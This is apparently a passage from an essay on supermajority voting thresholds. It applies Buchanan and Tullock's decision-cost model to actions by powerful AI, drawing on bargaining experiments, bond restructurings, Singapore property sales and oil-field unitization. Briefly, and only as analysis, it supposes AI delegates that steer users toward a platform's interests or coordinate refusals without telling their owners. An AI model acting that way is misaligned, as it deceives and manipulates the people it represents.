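Buchanan and Tullock expected demanding rules to hinder agreement more in larger groups. Miller and Vanberg (2014), in *Group size and decision rules in legislative bargaining*, tested this with 101 students. Groups of three divided £20 and groups of seven divided £50, and the pot halved each time a proposal failed. Under majority rule, the share of proposals that passed in the first round fell from 88% in groups of three to 75% in groups of seven. Under unanimity it fell from 74% to 67%. The gap between the rules did not widen in the larger groups but went from 14 points to 8, a change small enough to be due to chance.

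The second experiment also weakened the main finding of the first. For a given type of proposal, the voting rule had no significant overall effect on how individuals voted. The extra toughness under unanimity appeared only when people in groups of three received low offers. In groups of seven, people offered less than an equal share were more willing to accept under unanimity (75%) than under majority rule (51%). Miller and Vanberg attribute the failures mostly to the number of votes needed, to the many people who reject less than an equal share, and to proposers asking for more in larger groups.

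In the groups of seven under unanimity, members voted for 91% of other people's proposals. If they had voted independently at that rate, 57% of proposals would have passed, but 67% did because members tended to like and dislike the same ones. In a large population, a unanimous yes would be unlikely unless opinions were far more strongly correlated. Comparing groups of three with groups of seven is therefore weak evidence about how unanimity would work in a city, let alone for all of humanity.

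The artificial turn-taking in these games does not seem to cause the delays. In *Voting rules in multilateral bargaining*, Tremewan and Vanberg (2018) let groups of three in Vienna bargain over €30 in real time. Anyone could propose or accept a division at any moment, and the pot shrank by 10% every ten seconds. Groups still took longer to agree under unanimity.

### When settling quickly is a mistake

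In all these games, delay only reduced the money available. *Bargaining in the Shadow of Uncertainty* (Agranov, Eraslan and Tergiman, 2023) studied a case in which waiting could earn a group more. Groups of three students in San Diego could divide $24 at once or wait. After each round without agreement, the game had a 20% chance of ending with nothing for anyone. Otherwise, the next budget was equally likely to be $24 or a larger sum, $48 in one version and $96 in another. Holding out for the larger sum would yield an average of $32 per group in the first version and $64 in the second, so waiting was the better choice in both.

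| Larger budget | Rule | Small budgets the group passed up | Small-budget proposals voted down |
|---|---|---|---|
| $48 | Majority | 54% | 7% |
| $48 | Unanimity | 80% | 58% |
| $96 | Majority | 73% | 15% |
| $96 | Unanimity | 95% | 68% |

Majority rule led groups to settle too early, because a member who was offered a share of the $24 could not count on a share of the larger sum. Under unanimity, every member could be sure of being included later and so had a reason to wait. The difference remained even for identical offers. In the $96 version, 97% of proposals to split the $24 equally passed under majority rule, but only 35% did under unanimity. When the budget was fixed at $24, nearly all equal splits passed under both rules.

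In the $96 version, 74% of the rejections under unanimity each came from a single dissenting vote. These lone objectors were correcting the group's mistake, whereas a lone objector in Miller and Vanberg's games looks like a hold-out.

Waiting was still risky, and the unanimity groups had worse luck. Based on the shares of groups that ended with each budget or with nothing, the average group earned about $26 under unanimity and $27 under majority rule in the $48 version, and about $56 and $48 in the $96 version. The benefit of the veto was therefore large only when the group had a lot to gain by waiting.

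A gene-drive release against malaria could fit either kind of game. People who fear that the first version of the drive would harm their land have good reason to refuse it if a safer version is likely within a year or two, and a high threshold helps them block it. If no better version is coming, blocking the release only prolongs the malaria.

### Thresholds in between

Most of this research compares a simple majority with unanimity. *The Political Economy of Public Debt* (Battaglini, Nunnari and Palfrey, 2016) instead assigned committees of five a threshold of two, three or four votes. Each committee had 150 units to spend in each of two periods and could borrow from the second period's budget during the first. It could spend on a project that benefited everyone or on payments to particular members. The project might become much more valuable in the second period, so the best plan was to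 save a little.

| Votes needed out of 5 | First-period proposals that passed | Spending on the shared project (best level: 56) | Borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 26 | 99 |
| 3 | 75% | 37 | 13 |
| 4 | 56% | 54 | −3 |

With a threshold of two votes, about half of the committees spent both periods' money at once, and most of the private payments went to two people. With a threshold of four, the committees came close to the best plan without needing unanimity, though nearly half of their proposals failed. The budget did not shrink after a rejected proposal, and members would probably have accepted more proposals if it had.

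In Hoffer and Niederjohn's *An experimental investigation of the calculus of consent* (2025), seventeen groups of five first decided how many votes they would require, then chose a point on a grid. Each member lost more money the farther the group's point was from their own preferred point, and the group paid a fee for each vote it collected. Members knew these costs when they set the threshold but did not yet know where anyone's preferred point would be. Buchanan and Tullock imagined a person choosing a voting rule from roughly the same position.

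As the theory predicts, members wanted to require about 2.2 votes on average when votes were expensive and distance mattered little, and 3.7 when votes were cheap and distance mattered a lot. No group chose unanimity. Groups with lower thresholds earned more, but since they chose those thresholds themselves, other differences between the groups or rounds may explain this. Members also had an incentive to choose low thresholds, because a group that failed to agree received nothing.

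Discussion can matter more than the threshold. *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (Goeree and Yariv, 2011) compared simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity rules in groups whose members sometimes had common interests and sometimes conflicting ones. The rules led to clearly different decisions when members could not talk. Allowing discussion shrank those differences and improved decisions under every rule.

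Kwiek's argument that a supermajority rule gives more weight to strong feelings also has some laboratory support. *Voting as a War of Attrition* (Kwiek, Marreiros and Vlassopoulos, 2019) reports an experiment in which a committee had to pick one of two options, and everyone paid for each moment of delay until few enough members opposed one of the options. People with weak preferences gave up first, and the supermajority rule did better than simple majority rule would have done in theory, though no group in the experiment used simple majority rule. The result applies only when the group must choose one of the options, since opponents who are content with the status quo could otherwise lose nothing by waiting.

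None of these experiments tests near-unanimity. A 95% threshold differs from unanimity only in a group of at least 20 people, and the groups in these experiments were far smaller. There is therefore little direct laboratory evidence for or against Buchanan and Tullock's claim that agreement becomes much easier just below unanimity.

The money games also leave out the worst harms of both majority rule and unanimity. No vote could take away what a player already had, so a majority could at most exclude someone from a gain. Money is also easy to divide, so almost any objector could be satisfied with a larger share, unlike Bob, who wants Dave punished. Finally, the players were interchangeable, which may partly explain why unanimity produced fair divisions in the laboratory. *Some Unpleasant Bargaining Arithmetic?* (Eraslan and Merlo, 2017) shows in a theoretical model that unanimity can produce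 less equal results than majority rule when some people contribute more than others.

### Government bonds

Real institutions have used supermajorities in much larger groups with much more at stake. When a government cannot repay its debts, it asks its bondholders to accept less, but each bondholder would prefer to be paid in full while the others take the loss. For most of the twentieth century, government bonds issued under New York law let any bondholder hold out for full payment, because changing the amount or date of a payment required the consent of every holder affected.

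Argentina defaulted in 2001, and by 2010 the holders of about 93% of the debt had accepted new bonds worth much less. NML Capital, an investment fund that had bought old bonds cheaply, refused the exchange and sued. In *NML Capital v. Argentina* (2012), a US appeals court upheld an order barring Argentina from paying the holders who had accepted unless it also paid NML in full. Argentina defaulted again in 2014 and settled with the hold-outs in 2016.

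A collective action clause lets a supermajority of bondholders bind the rest. English-law bonds had long contained such clauses, and they became normal in New York-law bonds too after Mexico used one with a 75% threshold in 2003. Under the early clauses, the holders of each bond issue voted separately, so an investor who bought slightly more than a quarter of one small issue could still block any change to it.

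Greece counted bondholders' votes in two ways when it restructured its debt in 2012. Most of its bonds were under Greek law, so parliament could add a clause to them after they were issued. Law 4050/2012 pooled the votes across these bonds and let a two-thirds majority, weighted by the amount owed, bind every holder, provided that holders of at least half of the debt took part. The exchange then covered every Greek-law bond. Holders of foreign-law bonds voted separately on each bond issue, and hold-outs kept about half of those issues out of the exchange. Zettelmeyer, Trebesch and Gulati (2013), in *The Greek Debt Restructuring*, report that Greece went on paying these hold-outs in full.

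In 2014 the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, published a model clause that lets a government pool all its bond issues into one vote with a 75% threshold. The government may use this method only if it offers every holder the same new bonds or the same choice of bonds. To treat issues differently, it needs two thirds of the total and more than half of each issue. Bonds the government controls do not count. The clause thus applies Buchanan and Tullock's point that a group can safely accept an easier rule when the decision has to treat everyone alike.

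In *Restructuring Sovereign Bonds* (2021), Fang, Schumacher and Trebesch studied 23 restructurings since 1994 and found that collective action clauses reduce hold-outs, but in their simulations only the pooled vote came close to eliminating them. When Argentina restructured its debt again in 2020, holders of about 93.5% of the bonds accepted, almost the same share as in its earlier restructuring, but this time the clauses raised the total to 99%.

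Investors do not seem to mind losing their veto. In *The Price of Law*, Carletti, Colla and colleagues (2021) compared euro-area government bonds with and without collective action clauses and found that those with the clauses had slightly lower yields, which means investors paid more for them.

Governments have also tried to exploit the new rules. Argentina's first offer in 2020 would have let it decide after the vote which bond issues to count together. It could have dropped the issues where it was losing and declared the offer approved in the rest. Creditors objected, and Argentina agreed to limit the tactic. A threshold gives little protection if one side can decide whose votes to count after seeing the results.

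In 2010 Anglo Irish Bank, which had collapsed and been nationalised, offered some of its bondholders new bonds worth 20 cents for each euro they were owed. To accept, they had to vote for a resolution that let the bank buy out everyone who refused for one cent per thousand euros. About 92% accepted, well above the 75% required. In *Assénagon v. Irish Bank Resolution Corporation* (2012), the English High Court ruled that the resolution was an abuse of the majority's power. The vote mainly reflected bondholders' fear of being in the minority, so even a 92% share in favour (*s*) is weak evidence of agreement if those who refuse will be punished for it.

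Individual savers had a less clear grievance after the Greek bond exchange. They lost more than half the value of their bonds after a vote dominated by banks and other institutions, while the European Central Bank had arranged to keep its own bonds out of the exchange. More than 6,000 savers complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled against them in *Mamatas and Others v. Greece* (2016), holding that imposing the loss was a proportionate response to the crisis.

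### Apartment buildings in Singapore

Apartment owners who are outvoted can lose their homes, not just money as bondholders do. A developer that wants to replace an old apartment building with a taller one usually needs the whole site, and will often pay far more for it than the apartments would sell for individually. Until 1999, a collective sale in Singapore required every owner's consent, so one owner could stop it or demand a larger share for agreeing.

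An amendment to the Land Titles (Strata) Act lowered the requirement from unanimity to 90% for buildings less than ten years old and 80% for older ones. The law counts shares in the building, so a large apartment can count for more than a small one. Since 2007 the consenting owners have also had to hold the same percentage of the total floor area.

The minority can object before a tribunal and, if mediation fails, in court. The sale cannot go ahead if an objector would receive less than they paid for the apartment, after permitted deductions, or too little to pay off the mortgage. The sale must also be in good faith, judged by the price, how the owners divide the proceeds, and any connection between the buyer and the owners. These safeguards protect an objector's money much better than their wish to stay. An elderly owner who would make a large profit but does not want to leave the neighbourhood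 has no separate ground for refusing.

Large waves of collective sales followed, especially in 2005–2007 and 2017–2018. Both periods were also property booms, so the sales alone don't show how much the lower threshold contributed. Owners had sometimes agreed unanimously before 1999, but mostly in smaller developments, where fewer people had to sign.

The sale of Horizon Towers shows how a majority's representatives can misuse their position. Owners with more than the required 80% agreed to sell the development for S$500 million in 2007, while property prices were rising quickly. In *Ng Eng Ghee v. Mamata Kapildev Dave* (2009), Singapore's Court of Appeal cancelled the sale. Two members of the sale committee had bought extra apartments there, which gave them a reason to want a quick sale, and they had not properly disclosed the purchases. The committee had also failed to pursue another buyer's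 interest at S$510 million. The court held that such a committee must act for all the owners, including those who oppose the sale.

The threshold could not have prevented this, because the owners who voted yes did not know about the conflict of interest either. A higher threshold might have made the sale harder to complete, but it would not have revealed the conflict. The minority's protection was its right to take the case to a court that could examine how the committee had obtained the agreement.

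### Oil fields

Oil moves underground, so companies with wells above the same field draw from one pool. Each has a reason to pump quickly before its neighbours do, which wastes underground pressure and leaves oil behind. They can recover more through unitization, in which one company operates the whole field and the owners share the proceeds. Everyone could gain, but each owner wants a larger share and can claim that its land holds more oil than the others think.

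Wiggins and Libecap (1985), in *Oil Field Unitization*, followed the negotiations over seven fields in Texas and New Mexico. Agreement took between four and nine years, and in several cases the final unit left out part of the field. At the Slaughter field in Texas, the owners formed 28 separate units instead of one, then spent $156 million drilling 427 extra wells along the boundaries to stop oil from moving between the units. Some disputes arose because engineers honestly disagreed about how much oil lay under each piece of land. An owner bargaining for advantage could make the same arguments, so the others could not easily tell whether a hold-out was sincere.

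Oklahoma allows a supermajority of owners to force the rest into a unit. Its current statute requires agreement from the companies with drilling rights to 63% of the area and from the holders of 63% of the royalties, the share of revenue that goes mainly to landowners. The two groups have different interests, and this rule keeps the companies from simply outvoting the landowners. A state commission must also find that the extra oil will be worth more than the cost of the plan and that each piece of land receives a fair share. Owners who object still get paid according to the oil their land contributes. Texas never passed a comparable law for private land.

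Libecap and Wiggins report in their other 1985 paper, *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, that units covering a whole field produced 38% of Oklahoma's oil and 20% of Texas's in 1975. The two states differ in other ways, so the voting rule may explain only part of the gap. Even in Oklahoma, where an agreement needed approval from less than two thirds of each group, most oil still came from fields without a single operator. Owners still had to settle on a formula for dividing the oil before they could vote, and a lower threshold did not reduce their uncertainty about how much oil lay under each piece of land.

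Wyoming did much better, with 82% of its oil coming from such units. The federal government owned much of the land there and encouraged companies to form units before they started drilling. Nobody yet knew whose land held the most oil, so no company had much reason to hold out for a formula that favoured its own land. Of these cases, this is the closest to Buchanan and Tullock's card players, who agree on the rules before the cards are dealt. The timing of the agreement may have mattered more than the percentage required.

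## How do the two costs change when the actor is a powerful AI?

The outvoted people in these cases could usually appeal to a court or a commission, and their losses were limited. If a majority acts through a very powerful AI, the people it outvotes might have no such appeal and their losses might have no limit, so the external cost could be much higher. The decision cost might fall if AI can also do the bargaining. In Buchanan and Tullock's model, both changes favour a higher threshold.

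### Losses that the next vote cannot undo

Voters can reverse most political decisions, including some that needed a supermajority. The United States banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban in 1933. But a gene drive released by an AI could spread across a region before anyone organised a second vote. Other AI actions might be even harder to reverse, such as one that settles who controls all later AI systems.

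Buchanan and Tullock's external cost includes future losses, so it is much larger when a decision is permanent. Suppose losing a vote costs a person one unit a year, and each year counts 1% less than the year before. If the next election reverses the decision after four years, the total loss is worth about 3.9 units today. If nobody ever reverses it, the loss is worth 100 units, or about 26 times as much. In the formula given earlier, the best threshold allows a share of dissent equal to √(b/a), where *a* measures the harm from other people's decisions and *b* the cost of deciding. Making *a* 26 times larger raises the best threshold from 90% to 98%. If each year counts 5% less instead of 1%, the threshold rises to 96%. The cost of deciding does not have to rise by the same factor, because supporters of a blocked proposal can usually try again.

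When one decision fixes all later ones, the losers also have no chance to win later. A person with a 10% chance of losing the only vote that matters could have the same average loss as a person who loses ten votes out of a hundred, but might lose everything rather than suffer a few disappointments. The formula uses only the average loss, so someone who especially fears ruin has a reason to want a higher threshold than it gives.

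Moving away offers no protection either when a decision covers the whole world. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, the eighth chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock point out that a person who can move freely never has to lose more from a bad collective decision than the cost of moving. A family that hates its town's taxes, for example, can go to another town.

Ordinary politics also has checks that no constitution mentions. A majority that wants to persecute a minority needs soldiers, police and clerks, some of whom may refuse. An AI that could do all their work would remove that check, just as the AI in Cederborg's 51% case removes the risk of civil war. Buchanan and Tullock worried about a milder version of this problem. *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* argues that collective action can harm a person more than private action can, because the law limits what neighbours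 may do to each other much more clearly than what the state may do to them. The limits on an AI that no court could overrule would be even less clear.

Much of what a powerful AI does would not raise the external cost. If it reschedules a city's buses, the people who lose out are no worse off than after any council decision, and the next council can change the timetable back. A capable AI might also reduce the harm to people who are outvoted by finding a version of the plan that spares them.

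### Could AI delegates make agreement cheap?

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Seb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, argues that AI could remove most of the cost of reaching agreement. The economist Ronald Coase showed that if bargaining were easy, a polluter and the neighbours could make a deal that suited both, without a regulator. In practice they rarely do, because the transaction costs of finding everyone affected, settling the terms and enforcing them are too high. Buchanan and Tullock's decision cost is much the same idea applied to voting.

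Krier proposes giving everyone an AI delegate that learns its owner's preferences and negotiates with millions of other delegates in seconds. If a child on a street has asthma, the family's delegate charges any diesel truck a high fee to drive through, and the truck's delegate either pays or picks another route. If a factory's owner wants to emit more smoke, the delegates of 10,000 residents can immediately join together and name a single price. The same system could in principle ask 100 million people about a mosquito release, find out what each person fears, and revise the plan until enough of them agreed.

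Some residents might demand an absurd price. Krier suggests that neighbours facing a new building form a bargaining club, where each person privately enters the lowest payment they would accept. Software turns these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, and everyone gets the same amount if the developer accepts. Krier says this makes honesty the best strategy, since a person who exaggerates risks losing the deal and gains almost nothing.

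Suppose that 99 of 100 homeowners would accept $10,000 and the last one wants $500,000. If everyone gets the same payment and nobody gets less than their minimum, the developer must pay $50 million, although the minimums add up to only $1.49 million. If the club divides the $1.49 million equally, each owner gets $14,900, and the club has overruled the last one. Faster negotiation doesn't remove the choice between paying $50 million and overruling the last owner. A 99% threshold settles it by letting the building go ahead at $10,000 each despite the last owner's objection.

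Krier's other remedies would penalise refusal. People who keep naming very high prices would pay a fee based on those prices or lose voting weight, and a coalition that vetoed a project would have to compensate everyone who would have gained from it. This would discourage bluffing, but it would also penalise sincere objectors. A farmer who helped block the mosquito release out of fear for the land would owe money to everyone it might have saved from malaria.

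Krier admits several other limits. Bargaining needs an agreed starting point, such as a right to make noise or a right to quiet, and whoever starts with the right ends up richer. Rich people can also offer more, so Krier would decide some community questions by equal votes instead of payments. Better coordination might let minorities hold majorities hostage, a problem Krier leaves to future designers. Krier also thinks the state must forbid some dangers, such as an engineered pandemic, rather than leave them to bargaining. Many of the AI decisions that most need a threshold are probably of this kind.

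### Cheaper talk, but more of it

*The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues) makes a related argument about markets. Bargaining is expensive mainly because it takes people's time, whereas an AI agent is limited by computing power, so it can start earlier, negotiate with many parties at once and continue for longer. Agents would also make it cheaper to find out what people want, check who they are and enforce their agreements. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, also expects AI to make these costs collapse. Both works describe a world of many agents that represent different people. Obadia contrasts this with a single all-powerful AI, and Shahidi and colleagues explicitly exclude superintelligence, so neither work covers the kind of actor that could do the most harm.

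An agent's patience could make hold-outs worse. Shahidi and colleagues note that standard bargaining models assume people want to finish quickly because their time is scarce. A landowner who would have given in after a month of meetings could leave an agent arguing for years while spending almost no time on it. Each round of bargaining would take less human time, but there might be many more rounds.

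Congestion is another limit. When AI makes tailored job applications easy to write, employers receive so many that they struggle to find the right person. A proposal sent to 100 million delegates might likewise bring back 100 million counterproposals. A reader who replied to Krier's essay on the Cosmos Institute site expected similar bottlenecks and doubted that suppliers would always find it worthwhile to bargain with everyone. According to another reply, some transaction costs carry useful information. Somebody who travels for a day to object at a public hearing probably cares a good deal, but an objection that takes no effort to send reveals much less about how strongly the sender feels.

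Delegates may also be unequal or disloyal. If an agent bargains better when it has more computing power, the price of a good agent could rise with the stakes, so poor people would have the weakest representation in the most important decisions. Agents supplied by a platform may steer their users towards choices that benefit the platform. If an AI needed people's consent and also supplied their delegates, it would in effect be negotiating with itself.

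An agent can also misread what its owner wants, especially when the choice is complicated. Shahidi and colleagues compare selling a house, where most people care about price and speed, with buying one, where they may care about dozens of things. Deciding whether to release a gene drive is more like buying a house, because people may care about many different aspects of the decision.

Even if negotiating took no time or effort, the decision cost would not fall to zero. In Buchanan and Tullock's account, bargaining costs arise largely because each person hides how much they would gain from a deal in order to get a larger share of it. Delegates that serve their owners well would do the same. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each know only their own valuation, and either can walk away, in general no procedure without an outside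 subsidy secures every worthwhile trade. Some good agreements would therefore still fail.

Buchanan and Tullock saw that dividing a large agreement into small ones can reduce haggling, because nobody has much reason to hold out over a step when there is little to gain from it. Delegates could make this practical by negotiating hundreds of steps, any of which people could stop. This only works if the action itself can be divided, which would be difficult with a gene drive.

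### AI agents that have bargained for people

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let Claude models buy and sell their belongings for them. After a short interview with each person, the agents negotiated without consulting anyone and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. The participants generally thought the deals were fair, and 46% said they would pay for a service like this.

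Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which some people had a weaker model as their agent. For the same item, the stronger model got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet people rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant fair. A high threshold does not protect people from this loss, because those who get the worse deal don't notice it and would still vote yes.

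People may also refuse to delegate. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, with access to an AI adviser, a coach or a delegate that acted without approval. Earlier groups without AI had achieved 54% of the possible gains. Access to the delegate raised this by about eight percentage points, though the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The adviser and the coach made no measurable difference, apparently because people changed or ignored many of their suggestions. Even so, 44% of participants would have chosen the adviser for another game and only 19% the delegate. People who want a say in a serious decision have good reason to keep checking their delegates, which reduces the effort that delegates save.

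Both experiments involved trades that two people could make without the rest. Ali (2026), in *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, tested something closer to a vote. Copies of a language model represented three groups. One copy chose a single proposal, all three voted, and each group received a fallback payment if the proposal failed. In 12 games where the groups' interests conflicted, each played in two versions, 15 of 24 proposals passed under majority rule, and all 15 left one group worse off. Only two passed under unanimity, and both benefited everyone. A proposal that benefited everyone was available in every game, so unanimity prevented harm but missed most of the good deals, even though the negotiators' time cost almost nothing.

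A second experiment tested another model in 60 games under unanimity. The agent whose group was in danger always asked for a plan that would benefit all three groups, but the proposer usually put forward something else. Only six games ended in an agreement that benefited everyone, compared with 31 when the proposer could see how many groups would gain from each plan. The voters accepted every offer that helped all three groups, so the failures came from the proposals. Even 31 out of 60 is about what random choice would have achieved, because half of the available plans benefited everyone. Both models were far behind the best ones available by late 2026, so newer agents may propose better compromises. Still, the person or system that chooses the proposals can undo most of the benefit of easier negotiation.

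The order of proposals may matter just as much in a large population. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents bought on behalf of customers and sold on behalf of businesses. The agents did much worse as the market grew, and they favoured the first offer so strongly that responding quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of offering better quality. If delegates for millions of people had the same bias, the first plan proposed could win broad support even if it wasn't the best.

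For some time, people with AI delegates will probably have to bargain with people who have none. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people divided 12 points in groups of three, where any two could make a deal. Everyone was human, but the screen labelled some players as AI. In groups with both labels, the players labelled as AI earned about 18% less. The gap was nearly the same when the instructions described the AI as acting for a human, and it persisted in deals that all three players accepted. Even a unanimous agreement can therefore penalize people for being represented by a machine, without the penalty being apparent.

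### If the AI predicts consent

Bargaining disappears if the AI predicts people's answers instead of asking for them. Checking whether 99.9% of people would agree then takes no more effort than checking whether 51% would. Buchanan and Tullock observed that dictatorship takes the least effort to operate, since a dictator doesn't have to persuade anybody. An AI that relies on predictions doesn't have to persuade anybody either, though it applies a threshold in its own reasoning. The threshold protects people only to the extent that the predictions are right, so prediction error replaces bargaining as the main cost.

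Prediction might also help fill in missing answers. Because silence counts as refusal, no action can reach a threshold above 80% if a fifth of the population never answers. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, describes work in which artificial delegates voted for absent people and produced results in line with full turnout. It also describes a separate experiment in which people let agents play a cooperation game for them. The individual gains were very unequal, and most participants said they would rather play themselves.

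### When waiting is expensive

Negotiating faster saves little time if supporters still have to wait for trials, debate and a vote. With each month of delay, about 50,000 people die of malaria whom an immediate and completely successful remedy could have saved. An AI that detected an engineered virus might have only hours to act. In these cases *b* stays large even if negotiating takes no time or effort. People can avoid some of this delay by approving certain kinds of emergency action in advance.

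Competition also lowers the best threshold, because it makes failed votes more harmful. Suppose one country's AI may act only if 95% of the people affected agree, while a rival's AI needs nobody's agreement. If the vote fails, the rival may take the same action less carefully, and the people who voted no would still suffer the loss they wanted to avoid.

Rivalry also makes people more willing to accept an imperfect rule. In the earlier mosquito illustration, people would accept any threshold between 80% and 95% when leaving the matter alone cost each of them 24. If a dangerous rival raised that cost to 51 and the other costs stayed the same, they would accept anything from 50% to 98%, though the best threshold would still be 90%. Fear of a rival might therefore make people accept a simple majority even when a much higher threshold would serve them better.

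Claims of urgency deserve some suspicion, because anyone who wants to act can say that a rival is close behind, and most of the people asked for their consent can't check. Waiting is also sometimes beneficial, as it was for the students in Agranov and colleagues' study when a larger budget was likely. If an action is irreversible, people who wait can still change their minds, but this doesn't help those who die in the meantime.

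### How far should the threshold move?

Starting from the case in which the best threshold is 90%, the formula gives these results:

| Change | b/a | Best threshold | Dissent tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/100 | 90% | 10% |
| Deciding is 100 times cheaper | 1/10,000 | 99% | 1% |
| Harm to the outvoted is 100 times greater | 1/10,000 | 99% | 1% |
| Both of these | 1/1,000,000 | 99.9% | 0.1% |
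| Deciding is 10 times more expensive | 1/10 | 68% | 32% |
| Harm and decision cost are both 100 times greater | 1/100 | 90% | 10% |

Either hundredfold change alone cuts the tolerated share of dissent by a factor of ten. For a decision that affects eight billion people, the number of dissenters the rest could overrule falls from 800 million to 80 million, or to eight million if both changes happen.

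The second row probably overstates what delegates can do, because they reduce only the part of the decision cost that comes from negotiation. If that part is half of the total and falls by a factor of 100, while the loss from missed agreements stays the same, the best threshold rises only from 90% to about 93%. And if 2% of people sincerely object and would refuse any offer, a 99% threshold always blocks the action, however easy negotiation becomes.

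The last row matters when an AI's action has both larger harms and larger benefits. If it could do 100 times more harm to the outvoted but also 100 times more good for everyone else, the cost of blocking it might be 100 times higher too, and the best threshold would stay the same. The best threshold rises only when the possible harm grows faster than the cost of failing to agree.

### Which of Buchanan and Tullock's assumptions fail?

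In Buchanan and Tullock's model, voters choose a rule without knowing which later votes they will lose, but when the vote is on one decisive AI action, many people already know which side they are on.

The assumption of rough equality also fails. Buchanan and Tullock note that a person who expects to be the dictator expects no external cost from dictatorship. A company or government that already controls a powerful AI is in the same position, so self-interest gives it no reason to accept any threshold.

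Buying off objectors depends on enforceable promises. Krier discusses a problem that the economist Daron Acemoglu calls the political Coase theorem, which is that people with political power can't credibly promise not to exploit it later because nobody above them can enforce the contract. A majority could promise a minority a share of the gains in return for its votes, use the AI to make itself unchallengeable, and then not pay. Krier hopes that public records and automated auditing would make such cheating harder, but auditing helps only if the auditors can stop the cheating they find. Minorities that foresee this will ask for payment in advance or refuse to agree, which raises the decision cost.

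These failures undermine Buchanan and Tullock's explanation of why everyone would accept the rule. But a person who might be outvoted has no less reason to want a high threshold, since permanent losses, no exit and broken promises all increase what that person could lose. The case for a higher threshold therefore still holds for actions that people can't reverse or escape, provided that waiting is not itself disastrous. For now, it depends mostly on the greater harm such actions could do, because the tests of AI delegates have not yet shown that large groups can reach agreement with little time and effort.

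## Can near-unanimity stop both hold-outs and majority domination?

A 99% threshold applied to the whole world would let an AI act once 7.92 billion of eight billion people agreed, even if the other 80 million objected. Far fewer than 80 million people would object to a sensible proposal for odd private reasons, so a few eccentrics could no longer block everything. But most countries have fewer than 80 million people, so the rest of the world could overrule the entire population of any one of them.

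### One objector in a million

Suppose each person independently has a one-in-a-million chance of objecting to a proposal. Eight billion people would then include about 8,000 objectors, give or take 200. The chance of having none is e^−8,000, which has more than 3,000 zeros after the decimal point. For unanimity to have even odds, each person's chance of objecting would have to be about one in 11.5 billion.

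Smaller groups reach unanimity more often. If objectors were just as rare, a village of 1,000 would agree unanimously 999 times in 1,000, a city of 700,000 about half the time, and a country of ten million about once in 22,000 attempts.

Lowering the threshold slightly below unanimity removes nearly all of this blocking power. The table shows what happens to a proposal with 8,000 scattered objectors in a world of eight billion.

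| Threshold | Most people the rest could overrule | Could include everyone in | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 800 million | Europe | Almost surely passes |
| 99% | 80 million | The United Kingdom | Almost surely passes |
| 99.9% | 8 million | Denmark | Almost surely passes |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Luxembourg | Almost surely passes |
| 99.9999% | 8,000 | A small town | About even odds |
| Unanimity | 0 | | Almost surely fails |

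If these objectors were the only people voting no, the threshold could be as high as 99.99%, but one in a million is a very low rate. If one person in 100 votes no by mistake, mistakes alone produce 80 million refusals. A proposal would then have about an even chance of passing under a 99% rule and would almost certainly fail under a 99.9% rule. Refusal rates are even higher when people have money at stake. Holders of about 6.5% of the bonds did not accept Argentina's 2020 offer, and none of the bond, housing and oil-field rules described earlier requires more than 90%.

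If people decide independently, chance hardly affects the outcome in a population this large. A 99% rule nearly always lets a proposal through when 0.99% of people are inclined to object, and nearly always blocks it when 1.01% are. Even if the expected objection rate is exactly 1%, the probability that one person's refusal decides the result is below one in 20,000. Someone who withholds consent to get a clinic therefore has almost no bargaining power.

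The same goes for sincere objectors like Bob, who would rather have no powerful AI than one that spares heretics. One Bob is enough to leave the AI with no acceptable action under unanimity, but under a 99% rule he needs 80 million people who agree with him. In the discussion below Cederborg's earlier post, *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg considers worlds where one person in 100 or one in 1,000 is a fanatic of this kind. At one in 1,000 there would be eight million of them, a tenth of what they would need to block anything, and at one in 100 they would be right at the limit.

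### Eighty million people acting together

Real objections are rarely independent. People hear the same sermons and follow the same leaders, and a group that refuses together can still bargain.

If a project is worth $100 to every person on Earth, slightly more than 80 million people could block it under a 99% rule by refusing to consent. They would put about $792 billion of other people's gains at risk, so they could in principle demand up to $9,900 each. Under unanimity, a single person could demand roughly the whole $792 billion. The 99% rule makes the demand much harder to organise but barely reduces the total a successful group could extract.

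A group of exactly 80,000,001 people would be fragile, because it would lose its veto as soon as one member accepted a private offer. Each member could therefore demand concessions from the rest by threatening to leave, just as one voter can under unanimity. A lasting bloc needs more members than the minimum and a way to keep them from defecting. Governments, churches and political movements have both. About 20 countries have more than 80 million people, and any of their governments would have a veto over the whole world if it could dictate its citizens' answers. The government of a smaller country, such as Denmark, would need many allies.

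AI delegates could make such blocs easier to form. In Krier's scheme, the delegates of 10,000 residents instantly join to name a price for a factory's smoke. The same software could coordinate 80 million refusals, and a company that supplied enough of the delegates might be able to do this without telling the people they represent.

An AI that predicts people's wishes would be harder to blackmail. If it can tell that a person would be glad of a project, it counts that person as agreeing, whatever they say. Only sincere refusals would remain, if the AI is right about who is bluffing.

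Raising the threshold makes it easier to form a bloc large enough to stop a decision. At 99.9%, eight million people are enough, and at 99.99%, 800,000 are. Someone who worries mainly about organised hold-outs should therefore prefer a threshold well below 99%, while someone who worries mainly about being overruled should prefer a higher one.

### Who would be in the one per cent?

A 99% threshold protects people well if the losers from each decision are a random 1% of humanity, but persecution targets particular groups. If all of the world's roughly 16 million Jews and 12 million Uyghurs voted against a proposal, they would together have only about a third of the votes needed to block it. A group of 16 million could block a proposal on its own only if the threshold were above 99.8%.

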